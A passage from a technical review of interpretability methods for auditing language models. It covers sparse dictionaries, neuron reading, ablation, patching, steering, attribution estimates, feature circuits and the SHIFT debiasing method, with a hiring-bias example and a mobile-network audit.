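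Matryoshka dictionaries are meant to reduce absorption by organising features at nested scales. The first few features are trained to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on, which encourages the early features to stay general. In their best-trained model, Meng and colleagues matched the reference description for 80.5 percent of these early features, compared with 56.1 percent of features drawn from the whole dictionary, after filtering both groups to the same standard. The early features therefore seem easier to describe, although this comparison doesn't test whether absorption has gone away.

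### Dictionaries that change between runs

Dictionary training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same activations can end with different features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes from earlier work that dictionary features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. If one run has a feature for "woman" and the other has three narrower ones, both may reconstruct the activations equally well, and the auditor can't tell from the reconstruction error which run's features are closer to what the model uses.

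A simple precaution is to train several dictionaries and check which candidate features recur. A feature that appears in every run is more likely to reflect something stable in the activations than one that appears only once, which may be an accident of that run. A recurring feature may still be mislabeled, and it may still combine distinct concepts, because training rewards merging concepts that occur together in every run.

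Pairs of inputs can reduce the ambiguity. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which are trained on the difference between the activations for two inputs that differ in some concepts. Under its assumptions, the method provably recovers the concepts that varied, up to their order and scale. However, it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs. Choosing suitable pairs therefore requires some of the input design that an unlabelled search was supposed to avoid.

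### What the dictionary leaves out

The reconstruction $\hat h$ never equals the activation $h$ exactly. The difference, $e = h - \hat h$, contains everything the dictionary misses, possibly including the concept the auditor is looking for. Researchers often measure the effect of this error by replacing $h$ with $\hat h$, running the rest of the model, and recording how much worse it predicts the next token.

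Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time usually degraded a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that converting the error to compute is difficult because the right scaling curve is hard to find. The estimate is also from 2024, so it is more useful as an example of how to report the error than as a measure of the error in current dictionaries.

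A common way of reporting it makes the error look small. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the dictionary inserted, and 10 when the activation is set to zero. The "loss recovered" is

$$\frac{10 - 2.4}{10 - 2.0} = 0.95 .$$

A dictionary can score 95 percent and still raise the model's loss substantially, because the score compares it with a model that has been broken completely. A rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 could cancel the gains from a large amount of training. An auditor should report the rise in loss and measure it on the audited behaviour as well as on general text.

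### Good scores on random networks

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on networks with randomised weights. These networks have learned nothing, so none of their features can reflect a learned concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the overall scores were similar to those for trained models in several of the settings tested. Joshi and colleagues cite the Heap study as evidence that automated labels can score highly even on random structure.

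A likely reason is that the text itself has structure. Even a random network maps the same word to similar activations each time, so a dictionary can find a feature that fires on "Tuesday", and the label "the word Tuesday" will predict its activity very well. The label is correct, but it describes the input rather than anything the network learned to do. A high label score therefore can't establish that a trained model's features are meaningful, though they may be.

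In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tried a different control, randomising components of the dictionary. This tests whether a score depends on what the dictionary learned, while training a dictionary on a random network tests whether it depends on what the network learned. If either control scores as well as a fully trained dictionary on the real network, the score is little evidence of the learning that control removes. An auditor can run both controls for the model under audit and report how far each falls below the real score, much as Hewitt and Liang subtracted accuracy on random tags.

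### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods more fairly by giving them all the same concept and testing which can control it. One of its two tracks, causal variable localisation, starts from a guess about the steps a model uses to solve a task. In two-digit addition, for example, the model might store whether to carry a one. The test runs the model on 17 + 25 and replaces the features thought to hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If those features do hold the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. A method's accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

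The supervised method, distributed alignment search, learns directions by training them to make these swaps work. Mueller and colleagues used the same training signal only to select which dictionary features or raw activation dimensions to swap. As a baseline, they also swapped the whole activation. The table gives the average accuracy across layers in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable and model | Supervised search | Raw dimensions | Dictionary features | Whole activation |
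|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, colour questions, Gemma 2 2B | 79 (96) | 56 (76) | 48 (57) | 43 (69) |
| Position of the answer, colour questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 78 (93) | 57 (66) | 56 (66) | 49 (69) |
| Position of the answer, science questions, Gemma 2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | 75 (84) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) | 48 (64) |
| Carried one, Llama 3.1 8B | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |

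Dictionary features were no better than raw dimensions except on the continent task, where they were better by one point. Every method performed at chance on the carry-the-one variable in Gemma 2, so the model may not use that variable at all.

These results count against using a public dictionary to control a known variable. They are weaker evidence against using one for discovery, because supervised search needs the variable in advance and can't suggest one that nobody thought of. The benchmark also doesn't settle whether the MLP neurons that Cammarata studies beat dictionaries. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of a hidden vector, and on most tasks the raw dimensions they tested were coordinates of the residual stream.

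The other track tests methods for finding circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a task. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A metric $m$ records how strongly the model prefers the correct name, and the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

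where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit's preference is as strong as the full model's. Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at many circuit sizes and compute the average distance from 1. Random circuits scored about 0.75 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2, whereas a gradient-based method called EAP-IG-inputs, which estimates the effect of patching each connection, scored 0.03.

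Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model with a known circuit to see which methods would find it. The best gradient-based method reached an AUROC of 0.81. Patching each connection and measuring the exact effect scored 0.28, worse than guessing. They suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, and that testing connections one at a time can mispredict what happens when several change together.

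Later results come from an open competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams entered the circuit track. The most successful approach on the measure that rewards components helping the task was to average the importance scores of several methods. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, this raised the area under the faithfulness curve from 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs to 2.43. (Values above 1 are possible because a circuit can leave out components that work against the right answer.)

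The only team to enter the variable track improved on the earlier results by using low-dimensional and non-linear projections of the activations. If non-linear methods continue to perform best, some variables may not correspond to single directions, which would be a problem for every dictionary of the kind described here. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives another reason to doubt a simple match between features and directions. A single vector, added to the activations at four different strengths, steered a model towards four different tasks. Two vectors that each steered well for one task could also, when added together, steer for an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these properties, so features that a model learns by itself may not have them, but an auditor still can't assume that doubling a feature's strength doubles its effect.

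### Reading neurons directly

Given these problems, some researchers prefer to use the model's MLP neurons instead of a dictionary. Neurons are part of the model itself, so they introduce no reconstruction error and do not vary between dictionary training runs. Researchers used to object that neurons were uninterpretable. In 2023, a rater scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored zero. In an OpenAI project that year, about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable.

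Cammarata reports much higher figures for Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90 percent of these halves have one main job and 7 percent have two related ones. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. His audits are preliminary, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations he includes and on what he counts as one job.

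In Cammarata's account, neurons develop new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay.

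Tigges and colleagues tested neurons in a different Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. A judge given a neuron's description could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the alternatives were random text, which made the test easier. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and put back the activations that its description predicted. In the range where neurons fire strongly, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

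The reply by inneratom-ai notes that Goodfire's figure of 8 percent leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. With this block included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token. Even if each neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read an explanation that long, so an auditor would still need a way to group or rank them.

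Shone and Dunlap answer two further objections to using neurons as the unit of analysis. The first is that the same concept might look different in every layer. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. For the hiring model, this suggests that switching off one gender neuron would probably change little, even if the model relies on gender.

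Neurons have also done reasonably well in practice. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, without training anything. At detecting harmful text, these neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples but generally better than keyword or similarity searches. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

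Others are unconvinced. In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. *NeuronScope* (2026) still finds many neurons that fire on several distinct patterns. Its method handles these patterns separately and revises the description after testing it. In three open models, its descriptions predicted activations better than those written in a single pass. These results partly support both sides, because a neuron with several uses can still be readable if its label lists them.

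The strongest reason to keep dictionaries is that neurons cover only part of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that MLP neurons have little superposition, but that the residual stream uses something like it because it needs much more compression. The residual stream also contains attention's output, which no MLP neuron represents. If Linsefors is right, an auditor can read the MLPs neuron by neuron but still needs a dictionary, or labelled directions, for the activations that pass between layers.

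Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend neurons or attention heads for testing a specific idea about where a computation happens. An auditor who has no such idea needs a broad list of candidates, which a dictionary can provide. But the model's neurons need no training, so it makes sense to search them first and to train a dictionary only if none is a plausible candidate.

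## Testing causal role by removing, swapping and adding features

A search with labels or a dictionary produces candidate features. To test whether the model uses one of them, the auditor intervenes on it by ablation, patching or steering and measures the audited behaviour again. These tests can give conflicting results for the same feature, and each result can depend on details such as the value that replaces the feature.

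### Removing a feature

With the dictionary's reconstruction error $e$ included, the original activation is exactly

$$h = c + \sum_j z_j d_j + e .$$

To change feature $j$ from its value $z_j$ to a new value $v$, the auditor edits the original activation:

$$h' = h + (v - z_j)\, d_j .$$

Setting $v = 0$ gives zero ablation, $h' = h - z_j d_j$. In mean ablation, $v$ is the feature's average over a dataset, and in resampled ablation it is the feature's value on another input. The formula also works for a neuron, with the neuron's output vector as $d_j$.

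This edit leaves the error $e$ in place, so the dictionary's error isn't counted as part of the feature's effect. Suppose the hiring model's score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no" by 2.0. The gap falls to 1.4 when the auditor inserts the reconstruction $\hat h$, and to 1.1 when the reconstruction also lacks the gender feature. An auditor who compared 1.1 with 2.0 would attribute a drop of 0.9 to the feature, although 0.6 of that comes from the dictionary's error. If the auditor edits $h$ directly, the runs with and without the edit contain the same error, so it cancels out. However, any part of the concept that the dictionary missed also stays in $e$, where the model can still use it. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the concept.

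The replacement value matters because the later layers may never have received an activation like the edited one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for most activations. If a neuron's value always stays within 0.2 of its mean of 5, setting it to zero moves it 25 times as far from the mean as any real input does, and the damage is poor evidence of what the neuron's variation contributes. Zero is more reasonable for dictionary features, which are zero on most inputs.

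The mean can be unrealistic too. If a coordinate is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the data has equal numbers of each, its mean is 0, which no application produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and means both move a model's activations too far from ones that can occur. Resampling uses a real value, but a random draw leaves the gender unchanged half the time, which roughly halves the measured effect. It's better to draw the value from an input where the concept differs.

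When the candidate is a direction, such as a difference of means, the auditor can project it out of the activation. For a direction $d$ of length 1,

$$h' = h - (d^\top h)\, d .$$

Projection removes the activation's entire component along $d$, which is more than subtracting one feature removes. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$, $d = (1, 0)$ and the dictionary gives the feature a strength of 2, subtracting the feature leaves $(1, 4)$, while projection leaves $(0, 4)$. The remaining 1 came from the dictionary's error or from other features that overlap with $d$, and it might still act as weak evidence of the concept in the model.

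Projection sets the component along $d$ to zero, so it has the same problem as zero ablation when typical values are far from zero. Adding back the average component, $(d^\top \mu)\,d$ with $\mu$ the mean activation, avoids this. Projection at one layer and token may also fail to remove the concept permanently, because later attention layers can copy it back from other tokens.

### Swapping values between two runs

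For patching, the auditor takes the replacement value from an input that differs from the original input $x$ in the concept. If $m$ is the metric and $a'$ the value from the other run, the effect is

$$\Delta = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a := a')\big) - m(x) .$$

For the hiring model, the two inputs might be copies of an application that differ only in whether they use "she" or "he". Suppose the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores is 0.4 for "she" and 1.4 for "he". If patching one feature from the "he" run into the "she" run raises the gap to 1.0, that feature accounts for 0.6 of the 1.0 difference, or 60 percent.

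A patch can only reveal components that handle the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that deal with the language. Zeroing the same activations would affect both, along with everything else the activations contribute. An auditor studying gender therefore needs pairs of inputs that differ in gender but have the same occupation and career history, as in the search for the feature.

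The choice of metric can also hide an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between two logits (output scores), because most components add to it roughly linearly. A component that always adds 2 to this difference can raise a probability from 1 to 7 percent in one case and from 27 to 73 percent in another. Counting changed decisions is cruder still, because a feature can strongly favour rejection without changing the decision for any applicant. But the count is closer to what people care about, so it makes sense to report it alongside the logit difference.

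Swapping feature values between samples can change a model's output without transferring the other sample's answer. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that store facts from conversations and later use them to answer questions. They swapped the values of ten late-layer features between unrelated samples. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this changed 110 of 200 predictions, but never to the other sample's answer. The same swap with control features from the same layers changed none. The ten features therefore affected the output, but it would have been wrong to label them "the stored answer".

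### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching works in both directions. In noising, the auditor takes a run that shows the behaviour and inserts the feature's value from a run that doesn't. If the behaviour breaks, the feature was necessary under those conditions. In denoising, the auditor inserts the feature's value from the run with the behaviour into the run without it. If the behaviour appears, that value was sufficient to restore it.

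A toy model with two features shows how far the tests can diverge. Let the output be

$$y = \min(1, A + B), \qquad A = B = 1 .$$

Removing either $A$ or $B$ alone leaves the output at $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, but removing both takes it to 0. Each feature is therefore sufficient for an output of 1, and neither is necessary. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, is also zero, because $A + B = 2$ is well above 1, where the output starts to fall. The table compares this with a model that needs both features.

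| Output | Remove $A$ from $A=B=1$ | Remove both | Restore $A$ from $A=B=0$ | Gradient in $A$ at $A=B=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, A+B)$ | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| $A \times B$ | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising one feature at a time finds both features in the second model and neither in the first, and denoising does the reverse. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore recommends using both methods.

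A component that is sufficient to restore an answer may be only part of the circuit that produces it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron activates on the combination. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone fails if the second word is still wrong. An auditor who used only denoising would therefore find the neuron and miss the attention head.

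Real models also have backup components. When researchers ablate an attention head that copies the right name to the output, other heads sometimes take over the job. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these backups made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. The remaining 30 percent was enough to detect the original head, but it understated how important the head was.

Removing features in groups as well as individually is useful because a mechanism can depend on many features. Mao and colleagues zeroed the most important features for extracting facts from conversations and measured how much more this lowered the probability of the model's preferred output than zeroing random features did. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the extra fall was 0.70 with ten features and 0.72 with a hundred. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it grew from 0.22 to 0.36. An auditor who removed only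 ten features would have concluded that the larger model depended on this mechanism much less, when part of the difference was that it used more features.

### Adding a feature

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha d .$$

If adding the gender direction lowers applicants' scores, the direction can influence the ranking, but this doesn't show that it does so on ordinary applications. The model might be responding to a strength $\alpha$ that never occurs on real inputs, or the feature might usually be off at the decision token. The auditor should therefore choose $\alpha$ from the range the feature takes on real inputs, test several strengths and both signs, and also ablate the feature on unmodified inputs.

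Strong steering can also damage unrelated behaviour. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, adjusted steering directions to change the rest of the output as little as possible. Ordinary directions moved the target behaviour by the same amount as the adjusted ones, but changed the model's output distribution 11 to 127 times as much along the way. Steering results should include a measure of what else changed, because a model that has become worse at everything may also shortlist differently.

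### Ranking thousands of candidates

Testing features one at a time requires a separate run for each, on every input. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If a small change in an activation has a known effect on the metric, a larger one should have a proportionally larger effect:

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)^\top \nabla_a m .$$

Here $\nabla_a m$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to $a$ in the unmodified run. The auditor can estimate the effect of every feature at once with one run on each input and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. For zero ablation of a dictionary feature, the formula becomes $-z_j\, d_j^\top \nabla_h m$. For example, a feature of strength 3 whose direction raises the metric by 0.2 per unit gets an estimate of −0.6. The auditor can then run real ablations on the highest-ranked features and a few lower-ranked ones.

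The estimate assumes that the model responds linearly, so it fails in the toy model above, where the gradient is zero. It can also fail for attention. Suppose an attention weight is 0.001. Raising its pre-softmax score by 6.9 would increase the weight to about 0.5, but the gradient at the starting point predicts an increase of only 0.007. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that attribution patching misses attention that is saturated in this way.

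The accuracy of these estimates also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and real patching effects in two models that control robots. The rank correlation (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.097 in $\pi_{0.5}$, where the estimated ranking was almost worthless. An auditor should therefore check the estimates against a sample of real ablations in each model.

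Several methods improve the estimate but need extra computation. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at points on the way from $a$ to $a'$. In the toy model, when both features move from 1 to 0 together, the gradient is 0 for half the path and 1 for the other half, so each feature gets an estimate of −0.5 and the two add up to the correct joint effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to account for curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) runs some real patches and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the remaining ones. It also warns that accurate estimates for single features do not guarantee that a set of them will reproduce the behaviour. In the toy model, removing either feature alone has exactly zero effect, which does not predict the effect of removing both.

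### Predicting the effect of an ablation

Picozzi tested how well another cheap estimate predicts real ablations. It estimates how much an edit changes the model's whole output distribution, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small edit $\Delta h$,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta h^\top G\, \Delta h, \qquad G = J^\top H J .$$

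The matrix $J$ describes how the edit changes the final activation, and $H$ describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to that change. $G$ is a form of Fisher information, which measures how strongly a distribution depends on its parameters.

The size of an edit alone can be misleading because the same change in token scores alters the output probabilities more when no token is strongly favored. For example, if only two output tokens are possible and each has a probability of 50 percent, an edit that shifts their score difference by 0.2 produces a KL divergence of about 0.005. If one token already has a probability of 99 percent, the same shift produces a KL divergence of about 0.0002, which is roughly 25 times smaller.

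The test used a dictionary for one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model. Picozzi chose features on one set of 18 contexts and evaluated them on another. 57 of the features were active there, which gave 303 zero ablations. The Fisher estimate ranked the ablations almost exactly by their measured KL divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.997. The size of the feature's activation was also a fairly good guide, with a correlation of 0.896.

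A large effect on the whole output may have little to do with the audited behaviour, so Picozzi also looked at a chosen set of output tokens. Attribution patching predicted the size of the effect on these tokens with a correlation of 0.987, but the correlation was only 0.506 for the share of the total change in probability that fell on them. The ratio of the estimated effect on these tokens to the Fisher estimate had correlations of 0.525 for size and 0.935 for share. Attribution patching therefore suits an auditor who wants the features that move a decision most, and the ratio suits one who wants features that move the decision and little else.

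These figures come from a single layer and dictionary, and the approximation gets worse as edits grow. The Fisher estimate also takes more compute than attribution patching. One version needs a backward pass for each output token it considers, after which scoring every feature at that position takes little compute. The method makes sense for thousands of features, but for a few dozen the auditor may as well run the ablations.

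### Sparse feature circuits

A ranked list doesn't show how features work together. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built graphs of dictionary features, with edges representing the features' effects on one another. They decomposed every layer's activations into features and errors, estimated each node's effect on a metric, and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold. They then estimated and filtered the edges in the same way. The graph included the dictionary errors as separate nodes, so it showed how much of the behaviour the dictionaries failed to explain.

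Marks and colleagues first compared the effects estimated by attribution patching with the real effects. The estimates were accurate for most features and error terms but too low in the earliest layers, so the team used integrated gradients with ten steps.

One of their tasks was subject–verb agreement, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have". To evaluate a circuit, they set every node outside it to its average value. About 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 for most of Gemma 2 2B's. When they used individual activation coordinates instead of features, explaining half of the performance took roughly 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B. However, an error node holds a whole vector, so counting it as one node makes the feature circuits look smaller than they are. Performance fell sharply when they removed the error nodes for the residual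 stream. They also ignored the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to specific words that differed between the training and test sentences.

Removing just a few of the circuit's features destroyed the models' performance on the task, even with all the error nodes in place. This is stronger evidence than the node counts that the models use these features, because the error nodes could have compensated for the loss but did not.

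*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides software for a related method that works on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The method uses transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. The software freezes the attention patterns and rescaling steps at their values for a given prompt. This makes the remaining computation between transcoder features linear, so the software can compute the features' direct effects on one another exactly. These effects are exact only for the frozen model. A feature that works by changing where the model attends will often be missing from the graph of these effects, so the software also lets the auditor set features to new values and run the actual model.

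### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues then used their circuits to repair a biased classifier with a method they call SHIFT. The auditor computes the circuit behind the classifier's decisions, inspects each feature in it, and ablates those they judge irrelevant to the task. The auditor can then retrain the classifier on its original data to repair any damage from the ablation.

The experiment used short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could score perfectly by detecting gender. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each of two language models and examined the circuits, which had 67 features in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma 2 2B. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero.

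The table gives accuracy in percent on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
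| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

After retraining, both classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced data. The retraining used the original biased biographies, in which gender predicted every label, yet the classifiers did not go back to relying on gender. This suggests that the ablation had removed most of the gender information a linear classifier could use.

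Removing features also worked better than removing activation coordinates. Even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to choose 55 coordinates to remove in Pythia, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5 percent, because the coordinates that carried gender also helped to identify the profession.

SHIFT needs no labels for the unwanted concept, which makes it attractive when an auditor doesn't know what a classifier is relying on. This test was easier than such an audit because the researchers had built the dataset around gender and knew what they were likely to find. The task was also simple, and a circuit of about 50 features is small enough to read in full. An auditor would find it harder to decide which features were irrelevant to a real hiring decision, where a feature for career breaks might track both experience and gender.

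### Choosing which features to keep

Circuits for larger models can contain far more features than anyone can read. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, argue that auditors should discard features with little causal effect before paying to label the rest. Their method works with cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature can write to several later layers. It scores feature $f$ at token $t$ by adding up the estimated effects of everything it writes:

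$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \big(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\big)^\top \nabla_{h_s(t)} \mathcal{L} .$$

Here $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the difference in the feature's activation between the two inputs, $W_f^{(s)}$ is what the feature writes to location $s$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the metric.

Patching single features directly, rather than estimating their effects from gradients, worked surprisingly poorly for building longer lists of features. When Chen and colleagues replaced features one at a time, most had no measurable effect because other features compensated. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect. Direct patching was competitive for the top 50 features, but beyond about 200 its selections were almost random, while the gradient estimate could still rank the weaker features.

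To find features that matter mainly in combination, Chen and colleagues restored pairs of features and compared the recovery in the metric, $M$, with that from each feature alone:

$$\mathrm{Syn}(A,B) = M(\{A,B\}) - M(\{A\}) - M(\{B\}) .$$

In the toy model, the interaction score is the output with both features active minus the outputs with each active alone. For $\min(1, A+B)$, the score is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, which indicates that the features are redundant. For $A \times B$, it is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$, which indicates that the features need each other. The method adds a bonus for positive interaction scores. In Llama 3.2 1B, this bonus kept an early feature for tokens that start with "J", which scored just too low on its own but strengthened a later feature for given names.

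On the task of choosing between two names, 50 features chosen with the bonus matched the model's output about as well as 75 chosen without it. Matching the output took 100 features from the gradient ranking, compared with about 4,000 drawn at random from the active features. But in the Llama model, 50 features chosen with the bonus recovered only about 30 percent of the task performance, and 200 recovered 43 percent. The feature lists can help an auditor decide what to read first, but the auditor can't assume that everything outside them is irrelevant.

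### Are single-token features necessary?

Some dictionary features respond only to one word and its variants, such as capitalised forms. Their meaning is unusually clear, so they are a good test of whether a well-labelled feature also has a causal role. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million features from six language models for such features. They subtracted each one from the activation wherever it fired and measured the change in the model's score for its word. As a control, they removed random features with similar activation strengths.

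Removing the single-token feature lowered its word's score significantly more than removing the control in 178 of the 208 layers tested. The features therefore had a causal role, but it was often small. For features that respond to common nouns, the score fell by 0.06 on average, and only 13 percent of these features changed it by more than 0.1. For features that respond to numbers, it fell by 0.52 on average. A feature is "necessary" here if removing it makes the word less likely, even if the model can still produce the word.

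The effect also depended on depth. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a late feature lowered the score for that feature's own word 13 to 30 times as much as removing an early one, but removing an early feature disrupted later layers more. An auditor who measured only that final score would underestimate the effect of early features.

Cho and colleagues then measured redundancy by reading a ranking of likely words directly from the edited activation. They counted a word as recovered if its rank was at most twice its original value or in the top five. A high recovery rate means other features in the same layer still encode the word. The table gives the averages for three families of dictionaries.

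| Model | Dictionary family | Layers with a significant effect | Words recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5 |

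With LlamaScope dictionaries, removing one feature almost never displaced the word. Cho and colleagues attribute much of this to how the dictionaries were trained, but they tested LlamaScope and GemmaScope on different language models, so differences between the models could explain the result. The two Gemma 3 1B rows are better evidence that the dictionary matters, because they use the same model and recovery was 90.8 percent with one dictionary family and 68.4 percent with the other.

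When Cho and colleagues matched 627 features for the same words in the two Gemma models, removing the BatchTopK feature had a larger effect than removing the GemmaScope one. The cause isn't clear. GemmaScope uses JumpReLU to decide which features fire, but that choice alone doesn't explain the result, because JumpReLU features had a larger effect than TopK ones in a smaller comparison that changed only this function. Cho and colleagues recommend that auditors repeat their ablations whenever they switch dictionaries. For the hiring model, a gender feature that looks unimportant in one dictionary may matter in another, even though the model hasn't changed.

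## Controls that a causal claim must pass

Removing enough features from a network will damage it whatever they represent, so a fall in performance is weak evidence by itself. An auditor also has to show that removing other features does less harm, and that the harm falls mainly on the decisions the concept governs. Jiang and colleagues made both comparisons for a language model that answers questions about mobile networks. Their audit starts with a written rule and ends with a tested set of features, so it is a useful example of what these comparisons can establish and where an auditor needs more evidence.

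### An audit of a mobile-network model

As a phone moves, the network hands it over from one radio cell to the next, following rules from the standards body 3GPP. One rule defines the "A3 event", which occurs when a neighbouring cell's signal exceeds the serving cell's by a set margin:

$$M_n + O_n > M_s + H + O .$$

Here $M_n$ and $M_s$ are the measured signals of the neighbouring and serving cells, $O_n$ adjusts for the neighbour's frequency and cell, $O$ is an offset for the event, and $H$ is an extra margin that keeps a brief fluctuation from causing a handover. Suppose $O_n = 0$, $H = 2$, $O = 3$ and the serving cell measures −100. A neighbour at −96 is stronger by only 4, so the condition fails. A neighbour at −94 is stronger by 6, so the condition holds. A short program can check the condition for any recorded scenario, so two auditors using the same rule will get the same labels.

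Jiang and colleagues wrote such programs for 15 concepts. Five were bands of signal strength, and the others included the A3 event, the handover procedure and three deployment scenarios. They used LoRA to adapt Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, to questions built from the signalling logs of 4G field tests. Training on 500 questions raised the model's accuracy on 1,000 held-out questions from 10.0 to 59.2 percent. They then trained dictionaries at eight layers on activations from another 3,500 questions.

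At the first layer, 151 dictionary features, about half of the active ones, were aligned with at least one concept, meaning they fired significantly more strongly when that concept was present. They covered 12 of the 15 concepts, all except the deployment scenarios.

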